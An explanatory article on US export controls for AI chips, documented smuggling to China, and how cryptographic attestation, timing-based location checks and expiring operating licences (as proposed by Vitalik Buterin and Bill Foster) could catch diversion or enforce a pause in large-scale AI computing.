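# From export-compliance features on AI chips to compute licences that could enforce a pause

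## Export controls, chip smuggling and the proposed path to a pause

AI chips are data-centre processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, and companies link thousands of them to train a large model. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have still moved large numbers there, and Congress is close to requiring that exported chips come with a way to check that they remain in the locations specified in their export licences.

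Some people who worry about the pace of AI development hope the same technology could enforce a pause, meaning a temporary halt to large-scale AI computing. They reason that a chip that can prove its identity, report to a distant server and accept new software from its maker could also be made to run only with a current permission. A group of governments that controlled those permissions could then impose a pause by declining to renew them.

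### What the controls forbid

US law requires an export licence, which is government permission for a shipment, when certain AI chips go to certain places or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant one. The requirement still applies after the first sale, so a Malaysian company that sends an American chip on to China needs a licence just as the original seller would have.

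The interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is meant to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models, whether military or civilian, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The basic restriction covers China, Hong Kong and Macau, as well as companies headquartered there that take delivery elsewhere, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

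BIS has changed the limits on which chips can be exported several times. It scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the precision of the numbers it works on. Since January 2026 it has considered sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. This covers chips roughly equivalent to Nvidia's H200, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Chips from the next generation, Blackwell, remain barred from sale to China.

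A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 widened the controls. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Even if the chips never enter China, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows they will be in a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 570 chips at the January ceiling.

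BIS issues licences and also sends agents to check that delivered goods are where the buyer promised to keep them. In June 2025, for instance, its agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024, as Business Today reported in *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that BIS lacks the scale, tools and reach to follow chips through global supply chains. BIS also does not always set its own policy, and it announced the November rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

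### How chips reach China anyway

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears before anyone asks about them.

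The best-documented case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people over servers from an American manufacturer. The Department of Justice describes the alleged scheme in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer delivered them through Taiwan, and the buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

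The manufacturer's auditors came to inspect the servers, and the Commerce Department came later. Prosecutors say the conspirators staged thousands of non-working replicas for these visits. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker Ting-Wei Sun and an associate preparing for the government's visit by removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas and their boxes.

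Liaw and Chang are presumed innocent. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers with*. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but press accounts take it to be the Californian firm Super Micro, which is not a defendant.

The total amount smuggled is harder to establish. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is a chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted that total for doubtful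 allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by a plausible volume for each. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. Their closeness is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on some of the same press reporting. The overall range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

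Customs records offer a rough cross-check on estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. The Chinese share is alarming for export enforcement, but the global share matters more for a pause, because catching every smuggled chip would still leave about 97% of the world's AI computing power unaffected. Export enforcement can therefore help with a pause only through features that are also on honest buyers' chips.

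### Keys, signatures and firmware

Inspectors can identify a chip more reliably by a secret number stored inside it than by a serial number on its box, because the secret number is much harder to move to a replica. The chip can use cryptography to prove that it holds the number without revealing it.

The method relies on two keys generated together, one secret and one public. The holder uses the secret key and a message to compute a number called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but only someone with the secret key can produce a matching signature.

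A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest digital signature schemes, uses the numbers 33 and 3 as the public key and 7 as the secret key. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. If someone had changed the message to 5, the check would still have given 4 and exposed the change. Working out the secret 7 from the public numbers requires knowing that 33 is 3 × 11. That is easy to see, but real RSA keys use numbers of six hundred digits or more, and nobody knows a way to factor those in a useful time. Many chips use newer schemes based on different mathematics, whose signatures are also easy to check but hard to forge.

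Programs are too long to sign whole, so the signer first reduces the program to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs that. Changing one character of the program changes the hash, which makes the old signature invalid.

An AI chip can sign outgoing messages and check signatures on incoming ones. It signs with its device key, a secret number that differs from chip to chip. A remote computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the computer checks the reply against a public key that the manufacturer has vouched for. The number is new each time, so an earlier reply can't be reused. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain a key that could be used to check their location.

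Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key and builds the means of checking that signature into a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. When the chip powers on, a small fixed program checks the first piece of firmware before running it, that piece checks the next, and so on. If a signature is invalid, the process stops. This is called secure boot, and it prevents the chip's owner from running their own firmware unless they find a flaw. The manufacturer can change how the chip behaves by signing an update, but the update has no effect until someone installs it.

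An operating licence would be an additional signed message in which an authority permits a chip to run until a set date. The chip's firmware would check the signature and the date, and refuse to run the chip if either check failed. An export licence permits a shipment but gives no control over the chip after it arrives.

### The case for starting with export enforcement

Apart from the licence check itself, much of this machinery is useful for catching smugglers. That overlap is the basis of an incremental argument, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, has proposed moving in stages. The reasoning has four premises:

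1. Enforcing export controls puts functions on AI chips for proving identity, reporting to a remote party and accepting secure updates.
2. A pause needs the same functions, because an authority must know which chips exist, see whether they are running and be able to install a check on its permissions.
3. The institutions that governments build for export enforcement, such as inspectorates, key-holders and networks of servers, can be adapted to a pause.
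4. Export enforcement has political support that a pause lacks.

If all four hold, people who want a pause to be possible should support export-compliance features now, whatever they think of the contest with China.

The fourth premise has the most evidence behind it. Foster wrote in a post, quoted in The Straits Times article *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access to*, that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously. Senators as far apart politically as Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks have pressed for tighter chip controls. But these legislators agree on keeping chips away from China, which shows little about how they would vote on a measure that could also switch off data centres in Virginia.

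The first premise is a forecast that the law may not bear out. The committee's text of March 2026 counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, so the Commerce Department could in principle send more inspectors without changing the chips. The second premise, even if true, covers only part of what a pause requires. A location check produces a report, and an official then decides how to respond. A pause by licence requires chips that stop by themselves when the licence expires, and export enforcement does not need that function.

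The strategy as a whole faces two objections. Export features may entrench national control, because a government that holds the keys and the monitoring network for its own purposes has little reason to share them later. They may also provoke resistance that blocks the later steps, since foreign buyers who distrust chips with American controls can, as CSIS warns, turn to suppliers whose chips have none.

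In early December 2026 the first step was close to becoming law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence package, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland, who cited people familiar with the talks. The package was not yet public and Congress still had to pass it, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Nvidia, which had fought the Chip Security Act, announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying where chips are.

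## Operating licences that could stop AI chips

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, have each described in some detail how operating licences could make AI chips stop by themselves, as a pause would require. Foster's licence would name a particular chip, while Buterin's would apply to every chip at once. This difference determines whether a system for catching smugglers could also enforce a pause that rival governments would trust.

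The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, describes two ways to control AI through its hardware. Governments can control where the hardware goes, as they do with export licences, or manufacturers can change its design, which operating licences need. The brief's reasons for working through hardware are that frontier AI needs enormous computing power and that development on this scale is detectable.

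### Buterin's weekly authorisation

Buterin's proposal began as a reply to critics of d/acc, his view that people should speed up technologies that protect them without concentrating power. AI safety researchers objected that there might be no time for this. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they said, someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his view and set out the regulation he would support if it were right. His first choice was legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that does harm. He would support hardware controls only if he became convinced that something stronger was needed.

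The aim would be to have the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks even a short delay would be valuable, because a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as existing ideas for a pause, then describes a more advanced one. Each piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Any one of the three could start a pause by withholding its signature.

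He gives only an outline, but the steps follow from how signatures work. Each week the three bodies would agree on a message such as "covered hardware may run until midnight on 12 January", sign it with their secret keys and publish the result. Data-centre operators would download this short file and pass it to their machines. The trusted chip in each machine would check the signatures against three public keys it stores, compare the date with its own clock and let the machine run until then. To start a pause, the bodies would publish nothing the following week.

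Buterin calls the signatures "device-independent" because the message doesn't mention any particular machine, so the same file would work in Ohio and in Shenzhen. The bodies would have no practical way to approve one machine without approving the rest, which is what he means by all-or-nothing.

That reasoning has a gap, because the bodies could sign a permission and give it privately to a favoured army, whose machines would then run while everyone else's stopped. The file would work on any machine, but nobody else would have it. Buterin suggests closing the gap with an optional requirement: the chip would also need a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger copied across many computers, and a zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Any permission that ran the army's machines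 would then have to be public, and any other operator could copy it.

Buterin wants the system to bind everyone because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He worries that shutdowns imposed by law would gradually acquire such exemptions. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, described a later US proposal for a legal shutdown. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The fines might persuade a company to comply, but its chips would be able to run either way, and the order would have little force against a foreign government. Buterin also thinks that rules like the $100 million threshold go out of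 date. He criticised a Californian bill with the same threshold because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million and developers were using more of their computing to run models after training.

Buterin also argues that the scheme would leave laptops and other consumer hardware alone, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to them. He says a target of 90 to 99% would make it unnecessary to force harsh measures on small countries, and that the system would do developers little harm until a pause began.

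That last claim looks too optimistic. If one of the three bodies lost its key, suffered a cyberattack or fell into an internal dispute, the world's AI data centres would stop within a week even though nobody had decided on a pause. Longer permissions would give the bodies more time to recover but would delay a real pause. Developers, and every hospital or bank that relied on their services, would have to plan for an accidental shutdown from the day the system started.

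A real pause would affect those users too, because the system is all-or-nothing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. Weekly signatures could not make that distinction, because a machine training a new model and one answering a patient's questions would need the same file. The safe applications would have to run on the hardware the scheme left out, which would be 1 to 10% of the world's computing power under Buterin's target.

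Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap, because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does now. But he still supported the idea in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a halt to building large AI data centres. Buterin replied that it would be better to prepare the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99% at a critical moment, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

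### Foster's staged plan

In his May 2025 talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster described a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection but was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. His first step against such smuggling is to make chips prove where they are. He pointed out that this would reveal the theft but not stop the thief from using the chips, so his second step is licences that expire.

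In the scheme Foster described, a chip's firmware would check its licence at every start-up against a timer that the owner could not alter, and the chip would not start if the licence had expired. The owner would renew the licence about every six months. Foster calls this "offline licensing" because the chip would need no contact with the issuer between renewals. He said that Nvidia's GPU modules already include a suitable timer.

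Foster described location checks and operating licences as independent steps, and Congress has treated them that way. His 2025 bill would have required location checks but only a study of licences. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be harder to engineer than checking their location. Foster now plans a separate bill for the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

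Foster's larger ambition is for several countries to issue the licences jointly. He said that other democracies would not accept Donald Trump deciding alone who may run GPUs, and that scientists he knows in Europe and Asia distrust the US government to a degree he would never have believed. Six or eight countries control the technologies that AI chips depend on, such as the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Foster wants to split the signing key among these countries so that any four of six could issue a licence. Owners would probably have to report what they were doing with large numbers of chips, and the issuers could refuse to renew the licence of anyone who stopped reporting. Foster gave the example of Elon Musk deciding that the rules no longer applied to him.

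He called this his "long game". If it worked, he said, AI safety conferences would start to mean something, because governments would be negotiating the conditions for a licence to run GPUs. Countries that could set those conditions could also agree to issue no licences for a time, though he did not propose a pause in the talk.

Foster's allies may not follow him that far. He described the idea that the United States should at least know when smuggling has happened as "like pushing on an open door". His partner on the Senate version of the bill was Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican with whom Foster says he agrees on almost nothing else. Cotton has good reason to support a system that keeps chips out of China, but that is little evidence of whether he would let four foreign governments switch off American ones. Foster has shown the least evidence of support for this step, which is the one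 that would make his plan useful for a pause.

### Refusing one chip or all of them

Suppose the Commerce Department discovers that a distributor in Malaysia has sent 1,000 licensed chips to China. Under Foster's system, each chip has a licence with terms such as "chip 4471 may run until 30 June". The issuer stops renewing those 1,000 licences, and within about six months the chips no longer start, while other customers' chips are unaffected.

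Under Buterin's system, the smuggler would download the same public file as everyone else, and the 1,000 chips would keep running. The authorities could stop them only by stopping every other covered chip in the world. His design is therefore useless for enforcing export controls, and he meant it to differ from them. He wrote that export controls have a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy and that he would rather limit everyone equally.

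Foster's system looks more versatile, since it could refuse licences to 1,000 smuggled chips or to every chip during a pause. But it would also let the issuer exempt some chips from a pause. If the United States and China agreed to a pause and an American agency issued the licences, the agency could quietly renew the licences of 50,000 chips at a military laboratory. China would see its own chips stop but learn nothing about the laboratory. Buterin's device-independent authorisation, combined with the publication requirement, would give China a simple test, because any permission that ran covered American chips would also run covered Chinese chips.

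The test would be incomplete, because the United States could still build chips without the check or remove it from chips it already had. Buterin relies on random inspections to catch this. Inspectors would have to confirm that the check was present and working, which is easier than tracking every licence an agency issues.

Buterin's design weakens the incremental case for export features, which assumes that a pause needs chips to prove their identity. Foster's licences do need this, since the issuer must know which chip it is licensing and the chip must recognise its own licence. A chip that followed Buterin's design would never have to identify itself or report its location. It would need public keys, a clock and code that would not run without a valid permission. A list of chips and their locations would still help inspectors decide where to look, but the pause would work without one.

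A manufacturer could put both checks on the same chip, which would then need an individual licence from an export authority and a weekly permission from an international group. Because the chip would need both, the export authority could refuse a smuggled chip but could not exempt a favoured one from a pause. If either were enough, the export authority could use individual licences to grant the exemptions that Buterin wanted to rule out. Neither man proposes this combination, and it would need two authorities with separate keys, but it would let the same chip enforce export rules and a pause without one government controlling both.

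### How quickly the chips would stop

The two designs also differ in speed. Suppose every AI chip in the world has a six-month licence, the expiry dates are evenly spread, and the issuers stop renewing today. One sixth of the licences run out each month, so half the chips are still running after three months. The 90% cut that Buterin sets as his minimum takes 5.4 months, and a 99% cut takes almost six. Over the six months, the chips do as much work as they would normally do in three.

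A single company's licences may also be spread unevenly. A developer that renewed all its licences the day before the decision could train a model at full strength for six months. That is a long time in this field, because the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade, according to the UN brief.

Chips that check their licences only at start-up could run for longer still, because they do not check again until they restart. Suppose operators restart each machine every three months, on dates unrelated to its licence. Three months after renewals stop, half the licences have expired, but only about half of the chips with expired licences have restarted since expiry, so about three quarters of all chips are still running. An operator who wanted to evade the pause would avoid restarting for as long as possible, although faults and software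 updates would eventually force a restart.

Buterin's weekly permissions expire for every chip at the same moment. If the three bodies decided on a pause the day after signing, the chips would run for six more days. The delay could never exceed seven days unless the bodies signed in advance. If they published each permission two days early, to give operators time to fetch it, the longest delay would be nine days. The chips would also have to check the date while running, as Buterin's proposal implies, because a chip that checked only at startup could keep running after its permission expired.

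The share of chips still running in each case would be:

| Time since renewals stopped | Six-month licences, checked continuously | Six-month licences, checked at start-up only, with a restart every three months | Weekly permission for all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 96% | almost 100% | 0% |
| One month | 83% | 97% | 0% |
| Three months | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Six months | 0% | 25% | 0% |
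| Nine months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Foster's licences could stop chips sooner if they were shorter or if chips checked them every hour. Six months suits his purpose, because thieves have much less reason to steal chips they can use for only a few months, and honest owners rarely have to renew. An issuer cannot recall an offline licence, since the chip may have no outside contact until the licence runs out. Using an export licensing system to enforce a pause would probably require shortening the licences at least one full licence period beforehand.

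### What a pause needs

A pause enforced by chips would need six things, whichever design it followed.

1. **An authority's public key on the chip.** The owner must not be able to replace this key, or they could put in one of their own and sign their own permissions. Buterin's design needs three such keys, one for each international body.

2. **A trusted clock or counter.** Without one, an owner could set the date back and use an old permission for ever. A counter that measures only running time is cheaper than a clock but easier to cheat. An owner could leave some chips switched off for a year, save the 52 weekly permissions published in that time, and feed them to the chips one by one after a pause began. A clock that keeps time while the chip is off would reject them all.

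3. **Code that refuses to run.** The owner must have no way around the firmware's check. Foster worries about a debug mode that Nvidia's public documents mention, which appears to bypass secure boot. The chip must also reject older firmware from before the check existed.

4. **A renewal channel.** Permissions have to reach the chips, and a failure in delivery has the same effect as a pause. Buterin's single file could travel over any network or on a memory stick. Individual licences need an issuer that keeps a record of every chip, and a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 of them at each renewal.

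5. **Wide coverage.** A 90% cut is impossible if more than 10% of the world's AI computing power is on chips without the check. Suppose that every new chip had it from next year, that no older chip could acquire it, and that total computing power doubled each year. The older chips' share would fall below 10% after about three years and four months, and below 1% after more than six and a half years. Nvidia's existing tracking software is a long way from this. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, while Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if each tracked GPU were worth three H100s, 100,000 of them would make up little more than 1% of the total, and the software only reports on chips and does not stop them.

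6. **An accepted issuer.** Governments and companies must be willing to run their AI on chips that someone else can stop. Foster would give the decision to a group of democracies, and one of his aims is to keep the technology away from China, Russia and Iran. Buterin would give it to three international bodies, which he does not name. Scher and colleagues build their agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China, the two countries a pause could least afford to leave out. China would have no vote in Foster's group, and so little reason to put its data centres under the group's control.

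## Attestation and location verification

Congress is closer to requiring location verification, a check on roughly where a chip is, than to requiring any other feature that might lead towards a pause. The usual proposal is to send the chip a challenge and time how long it takes to return an answer signed with its device key. This answer is a simple form of attestation, a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. Whether these checks would help with a pause depends on which keys they add to the chip and how the chip uses them.

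GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer notes. Websites often guess a visitor's country from their internet address, but a smuggler can defeat that by sending a chip's traffic through a machine in Singapore, so that the chip appears to be there. Timing is harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light.

### Timing a signed reply

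Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a GPU to a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, stands in Singapore. The check has five steps:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the GPU and starts a timer.
2. The GPU signs the number with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the signature arrives, then checks the signature.
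4. The server halves the elapsed time and multiplies it by the speed of light in optical fibre. The result is the greatest distance at which the GPU could be.
5. An official compares that distance with the location in the export licence.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a GPU's reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the GPU is within 1,000 km. The maximum distance is *vt*/2, where *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time. The 1,000 km radius covers all of Peninsular Malaysia but no part of China. The southern tip of Hainan, China's island province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply. A chip in Shenzhen, the centre of China's grey market in chips, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

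Some signals travel faster than light in fibre. Microwave links and the laser links between satellites carry them at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a well-funded smuggler might beat the fibre limit. A cautious official would use the higher speed, which widens the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km. China still lies outside it. The margin is much smaller for countries that border China or lie close to it:

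| Landmark server in | Chinese city | Approximate distance | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip at 300 km per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Singapore | Sanya, Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Kunming | 1,300 km | 13 ms | 9 ms |
| Hanoi | Nanning | 320 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |

A chip in Hanoi would have to respond to a local server within about two milliseconds to show it wasn't in Nanning, and faster still to show it wasn't just across the border in China. Ordinary network delays could easily take that long, so landmark servers have to be close to the data centres they check.

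The round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server but no minimum. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because congestion, roundabout cable routes and the time the GPU takes to sign all lengthen the round trip. A 30-millisecond reply might come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because one fast reply is enough.

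The safe way to estimate a chip's distance is to count the whole reply time as travel time, even though this gives a larger circle of possible locations. Suppose a GPU usually takes 4 milliseconds to sign. Subtracting that from a 10-millisecond reply leaves 6 milliseconds for travel and puts the chip within 600 km. But if the chip can sometimes sign in 1 millisecond, it could be farther away than that.

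The signature matters as much as the timing. Ordinary network pings do not protect their timing against tampering, according to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018), a survey of ways to locate computers online. Attackers can make a machine seem farther away by delaying its replies, or nearer by manipulating the ping, and can combine the two to fake a location. Answering a ping requires no secret, so a decoy in Singapore could answer one for a chip in Shenzhen. But the decoy cannot sign a fresh random number without the chip's device key. If it forwarded the number to Shenzhen for signing, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

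The smuggler's remaining option is to steal the device key. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could install it on a cheap computer in Singapore, and that computer would pass every check while the chip ran in China. The method is therefore only as secure as the part of the chip that stores the key.

### Checking from inside the building

A 1,000 km circle around Singapore also contains Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur. A check that only placed chips within that circle would not have shown that someone had emptied the Singapore data centre Foster described if the chips had gone only as far as Indonesia. Foster has suggested a tighter check, in which a reply within 10 microseconds shows that the chip is within about a mile of the server. At 300 metres per microsecond, a signal covers a round trip of 3 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1.5 km away, or 1 km if the signal travels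 through fibre.

Each extra microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the radius of the circle, and producing a digital signature can take longer than the 10 microseconds available. Distance bounding, a cryptographic technique, avoids this problem by separating a quick exchange from the slow signature.

Suppose the chip picks a secret number, written in binary as 1011, and sends the server a hash of it, which commits the chip to that number without revealing it. The server then starts a timer and sends its own random number, 0110. The chip immediately replies with a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101. After the server stops the timer, the chip reveals its secret number and signs a record of the exchange. Only a device that already had 1011 could have given the right reply so quickly, and the signature shows which chip chose that number. Real numbers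 would be too long to guess.

The chip has to keep its number secret until the timer stops. Otherwise the owner could pass it to a decoy near the server, and the decoy would reply quickly while the real chip signed from China. GPUs also usually reach the network through a host computer, whose delays use up part of the 10 microseconds, so this version would probably need changes to the hardware around the chip.

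A smuggler could also move the building's server to China with the chips. The server and chips would still be within a mile of each other and would pass every check. Someone would have to confirm the server's own location, either by timing its replies to landmark servers outside or by sending an inspector to seal it in place. Foster's version would therefore add precision to an outside check but could not replace one.

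### Demonstrations and costs

Researchers have demonstrated a timing check on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Transformer, the landmark servers for the check ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that lets customers run programs in Google's data centres. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites H100 demonstrations as a reason to pass the Chip Security Act. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, does the same, and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

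The demonstration is good evidence that an existing chip can sign a challenge and return it over the internet, so at least one older generation would not need new hardware. It is weaker evidence that a full system for export enforcement would work. Transformer's account gives no distances, error rates or number of chips, and such a system would have to cope with thousands of machines behind company firewalls, including some whose owners were trying to cheat.

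Cost estimates vary but are low. A software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). But Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting space on existing servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might explain much of the difference. If the system covered a million chips, even the highest figure would be only $12.50 a year per chip, and an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars.

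Physical inspections cost more per visit and happen less often. Auditors can instead ask a customer to film a walk through the data centre, which is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares these options and suggests combining them, starting with timing checks and following up with a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. The replica servers in the March 2026 case could not have signed the challenge sent in a timing check.

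IAPS notes that timing checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip has to be switched on and connected before it can reply. A distributor of the kind Grunewald described can send chips on to China without ever plugging them in. The landmark server would get no reply from those chips, but it would also get none from legitimate chips that had not yet been installed.

A chip's failure to report is useful evidence only when officials know which chips should be reporting and by when. Suppose Commerce had a list of 8,000 GPUs delivered to Johor in March and required each to report by June. If 7,000 reported, inspectors would know which 1,000 to ask about, although the distributor would have had three months to disappear. The 2024 IAPS report recommended a central register of chips alongside the timing checks for a similar reason.

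### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a service that does part of this. It announced the GPU-monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each computer that contains GPUs, and the agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud. When Nvidia announced the service, it said that using it was optional and that it could not change a GPU's settings or operation. It also said that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", a sensitive subject after Chinese officials had questioned the security of its chips.

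Nvidia presented the service mainly as a tool for keeping data centres running. The agent reports temperature, power use, memory errors and how busy each GPU is. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* also lists each GPU's serial number and the computer's public internet address, which are more useful to an export inspector.

Attestation runs on its own schedule, daily or whenever a customer asks. According to Nvidia, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs. The agent then sends them to a separate Nvidia service. That service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. It reports a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the result appears on the customer's dashboard.

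Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but without signed proof, so a dishonest owner could alter a Hopper machine's software to report whatever serial numbers an inspector expected. This is a large gap, because the H200 is roughly the most powerful chip that BIS will now consider licensing for China. Nvidia probably chose to leave Hopper out of the service's attestation, since the demonstrations show that an H100 can sign a challenge.

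It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence finds a chip's location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software also timed communication between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers to estimate location about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* repeated the report but noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. Nvidia's launch post describes no timing check. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a newly enrolled machine's location group is "Unassigned" until the customer assigns it to one, such as a particular data centre or country, so a smuggler could pick the wrong one.

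If the service times signed replies, it could catch a false location label. If it relies on internet addresses, a machine in China could send its traffic through Singapore and keep the false label. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing how it establishes location and how far off the result can be. The customer-side software is open source, but that alone would not show what Nvidia's servers do with the data.

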